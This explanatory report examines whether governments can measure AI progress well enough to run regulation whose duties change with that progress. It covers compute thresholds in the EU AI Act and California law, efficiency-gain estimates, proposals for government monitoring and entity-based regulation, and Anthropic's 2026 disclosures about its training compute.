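# Government capacity to measure AI progress, and the regulation that depends on it

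## What it means for regulation to follow the trend in AI

Trend-tracking regulation imposes duties that start, tighten or lapse according to measured progress in artificial intelligence (AI). It differs from fixed laws written for the systems of the day and from policy that shifts with public reaction to each new product. For example, a rule might require developers to let outsiders test their models once the best models can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. If progress stalled before that point, the requirement would never take effect. Such a rule works only if someone can measure the progress and the law lets officials act on the measurement. Evidence of progress can come from the computing power developers use, government tests, independent indices and forecasts, company disclosures and incident reports.

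### The dispute over GPT-5

In August 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-5. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a significant step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual work. The reception was cool. *Is AI hitting a wall?* (Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2025), in the Financial Times, described users sharing pictures of elementary mistakes, such as a mislabelled map of the United States. *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (Newport) reported that more than 4,000 people signed a petition to bring back an older model. Firmer evidence came from the Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor, who told the Financial Times that his team had tested GPT-5 on tasks from coding to customer service and found it consistently mid-tier, though cheap and quick.

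David Sacks, the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, wrote on X on 9 August that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduced his argument in full. He was disputing the prediction of a "rapid take-off", in which one AI system would improve itself and leave every rival behind. If that were happening, Sacks reasoned, one model should have pulled ahead, but the leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking one another. He did not say that AI had stopped improving, and he allowed that the situation could change. He also called AGI overhyped and thought government censorship in the name of safety was a likelier danger than a runaway machine.

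Others did speak of a stall. Many officials under President Biden had favoured safety rules because they expected AI's abilities to grow steeply and become dangerous by the end of the decade. If growth was levelling off, that reason no longer applied. Heikkilä and colleagues reported that suspicions of a slowdown were already influencing US trade and technology policy, and pointed to a deal, soon after Sacks's post, that let the chipmaker Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chips to China. It is doubtful how much GPT-5 had to do with this, because President Trump had effectively ended the previous administration's safety-testing requirements in January, seven months before the launch, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts.

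Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, replied in *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* that a bad launch is poor evidence about the pace of a whole field. It blamed the reception on a faulty router (the software that picks which version of the model answers a question), tight usage limits and unpopular changes to the chatbot's personality. GPT-5 was also not much larger than the models before it, so nobody should have expected a large improvement. OpenAI had given a refinement the kind of name it used to reserve for major advances. Transformer feared that the episode would leave people like Sacks with "a false sense of security".

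Two organisations were able to compare GPT-5 with its predecessors. METR, a nonprofit, tests what AI agents can do on their own and estimates the length of task they can complete. Epoch AI, a research group, compiles data on AI models and publishes indices of their progress. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quoted METR's chief executive describing GPT-5 as "somewhat above-trend", and Epoch AI judged the gain since GPT-4 consistent with the longer trend.

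GPT-5 could be on trend and still disappoint. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* called it a solid step but nothing like a step change. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a safety researcher had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 quite plausible. When it did not come, the researcher modestly lowered the odds that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, based on the year's results as a whole.

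One release can also push opinion the other way. Bloomberg Government's column on the same launch, *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI*, argued for more regulation because a company that could not manage a product launch could hardly be trusted with AGI. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos proved so good at exploiting software flaws that, according to Platformer, the White House turned towards safety checks on new models and opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120.

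### The basic terms

Two years before GPT-5, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that strict requirements take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones, and relax if progress slows. Part of the appeal was political, since people who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still agree on what should happen if it does. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, use a broader term, adaptive governance, for rules that develop alongside the technology, and contrast it with "one-and-done" provisions. An adaptive regulator may respond to anything, including a scandal or a court ruling, whereas a trend-tracking rule adjusts its requirements as measured AI progress changes.

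By September 2026 OpenAI was asking for something similar. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called on Congress to pass mandatory, capability-based regulation that can evolve with the technology, and on governments to develop common ways to measure how far AI has come in speeding up its own development.

A threshold is the measured value above which a legal duty applies to a model or a developer. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and it places extra duties on the developers of such models. Lawmakers must also choose what the duty attaches to. Ball (2025) and a co-author describe a long-running debate over whether to regulate AI models or their uses. A third option is to regulate the developer, for instance any company that spends more than a set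 sum on AI research.

Those operations are the additions and multiplications that computers perform while training a model. Their total is called training compute and is usually given in FLOP. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform 10^25 in about twelve days if they never idled.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. GPT-5 was one in August 2025, but an equally capable model released in late 2026 would not be. Laws draw the boundary differently, but they usually aim to cover only a handful of companies. Bengio and colleagues meant the few most powerful systems, trained on billion-dollar supercomputers.

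An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, a tester might give a model access to a computer with a known security flaw and count how often it breaks in. In pre-deployment testing, an outside body runs such tests before the developer releases the model to the public. In the United Kingdom, this grew out of a 2023 pledge by three leading laboratories to give the government "early access" to new models. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, welcomed the pledge as a step towards knowing where and how frontier development was happening.

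Three public bodies do most of this work for the governments this report covers. The American one is a small centre in the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests models for the British government. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act.

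### A worked example

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) works out a trend-tracking rule in unusual detail, modeled on banking regulation. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators began to require banks to hold more capital when lending across the economy was growing unusually fast, and less when that growth slowed. Mehta would treat AI developers the same way, starting with the systems they use inside their own companies, and proposes the scheme as a voluntary pilot that could later become law.

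Each model *m* gets a score for how much damage it could do if it went wrong, which Mehta calls Effective Compute-at-Risk:

ECAR(*m*) = *C*(*m*) × *A*(*m*) × *R*(*m*)

Here *C* is the model's effective training compute. *A* is its autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system in the industry so far. *R* is its reach on the same kind of scale, where 1 is the most widely deployed model. For example, a hypothetical model with an effective compute of 10^26 operations, an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.2 would score 10^25. Because *A* and *R* are relative, an unchanged model's score falls when a more autonomous or more widely used rival appears.

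A model with a high score gets heavier safeguards, such as isolation from networks, independent audits or a limit on how fast the company may deploy it. A second number, the Capability Surge Index, measures the trend. It is based mainly on how fast the combined ECAR of the most important laboratories has changed over a recent window of weeks to a few quarters. It also uses two faster signals: whether any model has crossed a danger level that officials declared in advance, and how steeply scores are rising on standard tests of AI agents. Safeguards tighten across the industry during a surge and relax in calmer periods. These changes are only partly automatic, because the official in charge must respond publicly to the index but makes the final decision.

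The index measures the speed of AI progress, while the milestones of Bengio and colleagues mark levels of capability. If progress stopped just after models became able to help a novice make a biological weapon, a duty tied to that milestone would stay in force. But a duty tied only to speed would ease, even though the models were no less dangerous. Mehta's scheme mostly avoids this problem because it still takes each model's own score into account when the index is low.

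### Four decisions

Whoever runs a trend-tracking rule has to decide where to set the threshold, when a model has crossed it, when to revise it, and when to drop the duty it triggers. These decisions require different knowledge, so a body that is good at one may know little about another.

Setting the threshold depends mostly on understanding harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) proposed "if-then commitments", in which a company or regulator names a "tripwire" capability in advance, such as expertise in weapons of mass destruction, and adds safeguards if a model turns out to have it. Choosing a tripwire well requires knowing which threats are credible, which precautions would reduce them, and what those precautions would cost. Benchmark scores help little with this, because they do not show how much harm an ability would do if misused. In a follow-up piece, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) hoped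 that extensive public analysis would one day supply this knowledge, but observed that most tripwires so far had come from companies' own policies, with little explanation of how they were chosen. Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

Deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold requires detailed knowledge of that model. If the threshold is an amount of training compute, it has to be calculated from records that the developer holds. If it is a capability, someone has to run evaluations, and the result depends on elicitation, which is the effort testers put into tools, prompts, repeated attempts and further training to bring out a model's full ability. Bengio and colleagues point out that evaluations can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out,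 because a model that fails the test may succeed in a slightly different setting. They therefore want large safety margins. For instance, a regulator worried about models that succeed at half of a set of attacks might apply the duty to any model that succeeds at a fifth of them.

Revising regulation requires tracking many models over several years. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that training algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year. At that rate, training that once took 10^25 operations would take about 6 × 10^23 after three years, and a threshold fixed at 10^25 would miss a model as capable as those it was written for. Growing budgets cause the opposite error, because ordinary models no longer near the frontier also cross the threshold. Officials need fresh data to detect either error. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that adaptive governance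 in general requires policymakers to continually acquire information about capabilities and trends. The International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence for policymakers, first appeared in January 2025 as an annual publication. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field moved too quickly for that schedule, so they issued an update before the year's end. Mehta proposes that officials review, at least once a year, the categories of risk that companies report on, with an emergency route for adding new ones.

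Before dropping a duty, officials need reason to believe that the danger has passed or that the duty does not reduce it. A slowdown in AI progress is one possible reason, but officials need a series of measurements to distinguish it from a pause between releases, and a slowdown does not make existing models safer. The danger can also recede while AI keeps improving. If software companies repair the flaws that a certain kind of AI-assisted attack depends on, a duty to test every new model for that attack may no longer be justified. The evidence for lifting it would come from security engineers, not from an index of AI progress.

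## The argument that measurement must come first, and its critics

Officials need information for each of these decisions, and in 2021 they had little of it. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments build permanent systems for measuring AI. Critics dispute the separate claim that such systems must exist before a trend-tracking rule can work.

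### The 2021 proposal

Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, who worked at Anthropic, observed that facial recognition, faked video and biased image-recognition software had all spread before governments had a response. Officials mostly learned about AI by convening experts, which was slow and irregular. In other fields they had figures, such as inflation for economic policy and traffic counts for road planning.

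Whittlestone and Clark thought governments could have seen these problems coming. The technologies had been in development for more than a decade, and AI researchers routinely publish papers, code and test scores. Future progress also looked partly predictable, because research on "scaling laws" had found that language models improve in a regular way as developers train them with more computing power. Four years later, Caputo (2025) saw growing evidence that this pattern was ending, which would make computing power a poorer guide to future progress.

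The proposal covers both AI systems already in use and progress in research. Its model for checking systems in use was a 2019 study in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that their performance differed significantly between demographic groups. To follow research, officials could count papers by subject and country and record scores on standard tests. They could also track the computing power, data and money going into AI, which may give earlier warning than scores do. Repeating the measurements would let them compare trends. For instance, if AI for attacking computer systems were improving much faster than AI for defending them, a government could put more money into defence.

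The government could pay for new tests in fields that lack good ones. From 2015 to 2017, Amazon ran an annual contest in which robots picked items off shelves. The company then stopped, apparently because it was disappointed by the progress. A government that wanted to know how robots were improving would have had a reason to keep the contest going.

Under the proposal, the government would choose what to measure, keep the core datasets and search tools, and contract some of the work out to universities and companies. Doing much of the work in-house would train civil servants to understand the technology. Whittlestone and Clark warned against creating a measurement body that never connects with policymakers, so they advised starting with small pilots that answer a question some department already has. They proposed that governments examine only what an ordinary customer could buy, without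 access to company secrets.

They expected measurement to have benefits well beyond regulation. Officials could publish rankings that reward the fairest or most efficient systems, compare their country's research with others', and direct funding to neglected problems. Measurement would also let governments regulate sooner and with a lighter touch, and help them check whether products comply with the law. They predicted that without it, surprised lawmakers would legislate in a hurry and private interests would pay for measurements that suited them.

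### Two British proposals from 2023

By 2023 developers were publishing less. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it did not disclose the model's size, its training compute or how the training data was assembled, citing competition and safety. An official who bought access like any other customer could not have found these things out.

In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, Mulani and Whittlestone therefore wanted developers to send information directly to the government. Their voluntary scheme centred on a "training run report" for the largest or most general models. The report would give the compute used, the type and location of the chips, and the results of all evaluations. Developers would update it in stages, ideally submitting the first version a month before training and another a month before release. One policy manager and two technical experts could run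 a pilot. Early access to the finished model would not replace the reports, because the government could not run some of the developers' tests itself and, without the reports, would learn nothing until training was over.

They saw two risks. Reports might leak to competitors or criminals, and companies might stop running tests that could reveal a danger. To keep companies testing, the government could promise to limit how it used the results, and perhaps offer some protection from liability.

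A month later, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) made a broader case for government monitoring. The institute, a British research body, listed five kinds of information worth collecting:

- inputs, such as computing power and data
- basic facts about a model, such as its developer, size and cost
- how the developer built and tested it
- what it produces, including the number of users and recorded accidents
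- side effects, such as carbon emissions and loss of privacy

The Ada Lovelace Institute believes the government's main advantage is its legal power, because it can require developers to report in a standard form, while a university can only ask them to. The institute suggested three pilots that could start immediately: a public national record of harms from AI, regular statistics on compute use, and advance notice of large training runs. It also suggested that one central body could deal with the developers of general-purpose models, so that regulators did not make overlapping demands.

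### What governments have built

Britain, the United States and the EU all now have expert bodies with their own technical staff, as Whittlestone and Clark wanted. Pre-deployment testing goes further than they proposed, because it requires access that ordinary customers do not get.

Routine reporting has developed less evenly. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, checked seven jurisdictions for 15 policies that would produce evidence about AI. In February 2025 Britain had one, its institute. No British law made developers register models, document their compute or report incidents, so they did not have to supply what the 2023 pilots would have collected. The EU had 14 of them at least in part, although its detailed codes of practice were unfinished. The United States had an institute and a proposal for reporting models and compute, but President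 Trump had put the proposal in doubt by revoking the executive order behind it.

More information has since become available. Three US states have passed laws on developers' safety frameworks, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic voluntarily published figures on how it divides its computing power and how much of its AI research is now done by AI.

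### The argument step by step

None of these proposals claims that regulation is impossible without measurement. *The Closing Window* (2026) comes closer. It argues that governments need to know when to restrain AI development, and that without better visibility a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. Applied to trend-tracking rules, the full argument would run like this:

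1. A trend-tracking rule changes a legal duty when AI progress reaches a stated point.
2. Measurements can establish whether progress has reached that point.
3. The government applying the rule must be able to take those measurements or check them.
4. To do either, it needs staff, tests and access to information that it will not acquire without deliberate effort.
5. Therefore, measurement capacity is a precondition of trend-tracking regulation.

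The opening premise is a definition, and it limits the conclusion to rules that depend on a measure of progress. A permanent duty to report accidents, for example, needs no such measure. The premise also leaves open what counts as progress. If a rule uses companies' spending on computing, accountants can do most of the measuring.

It is less certain that measurements can establish how far AI has progressed. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that existing measures can usually rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another. A pupil who scores six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who scores four, but it would be absurd to call the first pupil 50% better. Lewis points out that one popular index of AI progress rises in a nearly straight line while another curves sharply upwards, and that there is no more reason to think that one shows the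 true shape of progress than the other.

This is a serious problem for rules tied to the speed of progress, such as Mehta's surge index, because nobody can calculate that speed without measuring how much progress has been made. It matters much less for rules tied to a level of ability. To find out whether a model can carry out a certain cyberattack, a tester needs a good test of that attack, not a general scale. But good tests are becoming harder to make. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure.

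The government could let developers decide whether they have reached a threshold, much as many taxpayers calculate their own tax. But the regulator would still need enough skill to catch a false or careless report, as tax authorities can by auditing a return. Governments can also act without any stated measure. ARI reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on criteria it has not specified, so outsiders cannot tell whether those decisions follow the trend in AI or something else.

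How much capacity a government must acquire depends on what it measures. The three-person team that Mulani and Whittlestone proposed could read developers' reports but could not repeat most of the tests. Published research is also a less complete source than it was in 2021. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that laboratories rarely share data on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. OpenAI published its own trend in November 2026, and Anthropic followed in December.

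In its strong form, the conclusion is that no trend-tracking rule can work unless the government can measure AI progress. That goes too far, because a rule based on spending or training compute can start from figures that developers report themselves. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds partly because nothing better may be workable until governments have agencies that can evaluate AI systems well. The claim is more convincing for rules based on dangerous capabilities. If a developer denies that its model has reached the threshold, officials who cannot test the model or check anyone else's test must take the developer's word for it.

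The weak claim, which is all the 2021 proposal needs, is that a trend-tracking rule works better when the government can measure progress. It is easier to defend because even a simple threshold goes out of date, and someone has to notice when it does.

### Five requirements for a usable measurement

A measurement that changes legal duties has to cover the models that matter, including those that developers use internally but have not released, which public databases miss. It may also have to cover foreign models. The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that much of the most advanced AI comes from outside Britain, where British regulators have limited powers. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, considers the difficulty of verification a basic constraint on regulating frontier development worldwide.

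Officials also need the results in time to act on them. An annual survey may help them revise a threshold, but it would do little to help them decide whether to require safeguards for a model due for release next week. The one-month notice in the British information-sharing proposal was meant to give officials time to prepare, though nobody had shown that a month would be enough.

A valid measurement reflects the ability or danger the law is concerned with. If a model's training data includes the answers to a test, for example, the model can score well without being able to solve similar problems elsewhere. *The Closing Window* recommends that governments track capabilities with benchmarks but concedes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities.

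Independence means a company should not control the measurement used to set its own duties. Whittlestone and Clark warned that industry could otherwise "mark their own work". Relying on companies for information may also narrow what officials hear. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined public comments on federal AI policy and found that universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied more citations to research and law.

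Finally, the measurement should be public enough for companies to see why their duties have changed and for others to see that officials are applying the rule fairly. This can be difficult even when the tester is independent. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the testers extensive access but redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could publish its overall conclusions and say that material had been redacted, but readers could not check much of the reasoning.

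If everything were published, developers could train their models on the test questions. Casper and colleagues suggest giving regulators the full documents and the public a redacted version. For a trend-tracking rule, the public version would need to include at least the result, the method and the reason for the decision.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would decide whom to regulate without measuring capability. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only five to ten American firms develop frontier systems, so officials could identify them without testing models. The duties could cover the company's activities as a whole, including how it guards its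 secret algorithms and whether it vets staff for people who might sabotage its safety systems.

One reason for this approach is that companies change more slowly than models. Another is that officials without technical training can follow spending more easily than training methods. A spending rule also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that even thresholds designed to adjust over time need such a definition, which will be harder to write if developers start updating their models continuously. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a duty triggered by dangerous capabilities gives developers a reason not to look for them. The British proposal for voluntary reports ran into the same problem.

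A company might try to avoid the rule by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law can already treat related companies as one, and that such tricks would be easy to notice among so few firms. A harder objection is that the rule could miss small but important developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example, and warns that company-level thresholds can also catch large firms in other industries that are merely exploring AI. Counting only spending on AI research would largely avoid catching those large firms, but the rule would still miss the small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely.

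A company's spending can determine whether the law covers it, but is little help in deciding when its duties should tighten. Suppose a company spends $2 billion a year while its models progress from helping with homework to hacking into power stations. It would meet the spending test throughout, and the test would never trigger stronger safeguards. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies could regularly disclose major new capabilities, but someone would still have to judge what the disclosures meant. They describe reducing uncertainty about AI's risks as arguably the main task of regulation for now. Their proposal could therefore help a government build measurement capacity, even though the law could take effect without that capacity.

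### Delay, private trackers and gaming

Asking for measurement first can postpone regulation indefinitely, because there is always more to learn. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models, and said that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. Casper and colleagues compare such demands with earlier arguments over tobacco. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence".

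Casper and colleagues answer by separating rules about what developers may do from rules about how they work, such as duties to register models, keep records and report incidents. Weak evidence can be a reason to delay a ban, but it is a reason to adopt reporting rules, because they produce the missing evidence. If a crude threshold catches the wrong company, that company does some unnecessary paperwork. This argument is convincing for simple reports but less so for the independent risk assessments on their list of 15 policies, which would cost much more. Companies may also fear that reporting will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers that stricter laws were necessary. On this view, a government can begin with simple reporting rules and use what it learns to design more demanding ones.

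Another objection is that private organisations already measure AI progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared progress on four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration on three, without using a government's legal powers. But the Ada Lovelace Institute surveyed private trackers in 2023 and found that they depended on what developers chose to publish, and that some might not last. A government could reasonably use private indices to follow the general trend and decide when a threshold needs revision. They are less suitable for deciding whether a particular company owes a duty, because a private tracker cannot compel the company to hand over evidence.

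Once a measure has legal consequences, companies have a reason to change the number without changing what it represents. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that if developers may leave out repeated calculations and abandoned branches of training, they can keep much of their work out of the total. Kaplan calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a legal limit on it.

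Regulators can respond to gaming by combining several measures, auditing developers' figures and changing the rules when companies find a way around them. This requires people who understand the measurements, so the risk of gaming is partly an argument for building government capacity. The risk also depends on what the rule imposes, since few companies would redesign a training run to avoid a reporting requirement, but they might do so to avoid a ban on releasing the model.

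## Training compute as a measure of progress

Lawmakers have relied on training compute more than on any other measure of AI. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to notify the government when they developed a model using more than 10^26 operations. The EU set a threshold of 10^25 in its AI Act, and California set one of 10^26 in SB 53, the frontier AI law that Governor Newsom signed in 2025.

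### Why lawmakers chose it

At the time, developers were improving their models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text. Because of the scaling laws that Whittlestone and Clark had pointed to, a regulator who knew how much computing power a company planned to use could roughly predict how capable the model would be.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes several practical advantages of basing regulation on a training compute threshold. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. It is a single number and costs little to calculate. A company that rents out chips can check it without seeing the developer's code. Small firms mostly stay below the threshold because large training runs are expensive. A developer that cuts its compute to avoid the law will usually end up with a weaker model, so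 evasion brings little benefit.

California wants to keep some of these advantages when it reviews its definitions each year. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the reviewers must consider, including whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this.

### How to calculate it

For a standard language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

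*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Training compute can be estimated with the formula *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *C* is the number of operations used in training, *N* is the number of parameters (the values inside the model that training adjusts), and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The model needs about two operations per parameter to process each token, and training needs about four more to work out how each parameter should change, which makes six. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, *N* counts only those.

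GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, according to the web essay *scaling laws as governance clocks*. Its training compute was therefore about

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 operations.

That is about a thirtieth of the EU's threshold and a three-hundredth of California's.

Another method estimates training compute from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, running at its top speed of 312 trillion operations a second, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. About 1,700 of them could have trained GPT-3 in that time. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and at 40% of top speed the training would need about 4,200. The developer knows all these figures, but an outsider has to guess the number of chips, how long they ran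 and how close to top speed they ran. The outsider must also guess the number format, because many chips perform more operations per second with less precise numbers.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. Developers then use methods such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and is adjusted to make successful attempts more likely. These attempts also use computing power, as does generating artificial text for training.

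Heim and Koessler wanted laws to count only pretraining compute, because later training usually added about 1% to the total and because other companies often modify a model repeatedly after its release, which would require a new calculation each time. But they also cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A count limited to pretraining could therefore miss large gains in ability, even if it leaves out very little compute. California includes fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) and reinforcement learning in its count. An explanatory passage in the EU's AI Act includes fine-tuning and the production of artificial data.

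Training compute does not include the computing a model uses to answer questions after its release. This omission matters more now that there are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A model uses about a hundred times as much computing when it writes 100,000 tokens of working as when it writes 1,000, and it may solve problems that it would otherwise get wrong, but its training compute is the same in both cases.

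### How a fixed threshold ages

The 2.5-fold annual gain that Bengio and colleagues cited is one of several estimates of how fast training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, a model that needs *F* operations to train today will need *F*/*r*^*t* after *t* years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that *r* is about 6. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of about 3. The table shows how the number of operations falls for a model that needs 10^26 today. Its last row uses the highest of three results that Ho and colleagues obtained from different sets of models.

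| Efficiency gain per year | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 20-fold | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 months |

Chips also become cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify* estimates that operations per dollar increase about 1.3-fold a year. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the two gains multiplied together would reduce the cost of training a $100 million model to about $13 million after one year and less than $2 million after two.

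Greater efficiency does not by itself bring the newest models below a threshold, because developers may use the compute they save for larger training runs. From 2010 to 2024, the compute used to train leading models grew about fourfold a year. A developer that used 10^25 operations in 2023 and kept to that trend would have used 6.4 × 10^26 in 2026, well above both thresholds. The models that fell below the thresholds would be ones that used less compute to match the leading models of a year or two earlier.

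Compute thresholds could also come to cover far too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to either cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time. Raising them would reduce regulators' workload but exclude more of the models trained with less compute.

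### Where the sixfold estimate comes from

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) made an early estimate of efficiency gains in image recognition. It found that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet, a well-known program from 2012, with a forty-fourth of the compute, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Similar estimates are harder to make for language models because many tests become too easy within a year or two to distinguish new models from one another.

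To get round this, Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability depends on its training compute in this way:

capability = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*

*F* is training compute, *k* is how much capability rises as compute grows, and *b* is the quality of the training method, including the data. Estimating *k* required models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way. There was enough data for only three families, Meta's LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average value of *k* was 0.168.

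With that value they could calculate *b* for other models. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A rise of that size lets a developer reach the same capability with about one-sixth of the compute, since *e*^(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

Much of the result depends on twelve models from one company. The estimated improvement was fivefold and fourfold a year for the first two families, but twentyfold for Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of that figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. With statistical error included, the estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold.

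The calculation also assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many techniques help large runs more. In an invented example, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A single annual rate would be misleading for at least one of those sizes.

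This is too uncertain to justify a law that automatically divides its threshold by six every January. But even at the older rate of 3 per year, a model that needed 10^26 operations to train would need only about a tenth as many two years later, so lawmakers have good reason to expect a fixed threshold to go out of date quickly.

In the same work, Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They estimate that it would still have risen by about 0.3 units a year with no increase in compute, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. A government that judged progress by compute alone would miss that part of the increase.

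### Anthropic's disclosure

Developers usually keep their training compute secret. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic revealed, in the article where Kaplan published its pretraining loss, that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and some took far fewer. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that these included models that had advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish credited better algorithms with much of the recent improvement, and said that progress may speed up as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs do not get much larger.

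In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that the figures included reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who had estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10^26 operations, lowered that estimate. The original guess had assumed a less precise number format, which would have let the same chips perform more operations. Nesov also pointed out that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations.

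Anthropic's figures show that a company could advance the frontier in 2026 with models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. They also cast doubt on forecasts of how many models will cross each threshold, to the extent that they rely on outside estimates. The figures do not show that efficiency improves sixfold a year, since they come from one company and cover less than twelve months.

The news also affects proposals for international agreements, some of which would have inspectors watch large groups of chips to make sure nobody secretly trains a dangerous model. If training such a model takes less compute, inspectors must watch smaller groups, which are easier to hide. backslashN called the disclosure really bad news for such plans. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require.

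### Whether the duty falls on the model or the developer

A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations can still come from a company that the law covers. In the EU, the duties apply to individual models. The provider of a model that exceeds 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be well above that threshold. Anthropic has not said whether any of its 2026 models fell below it.

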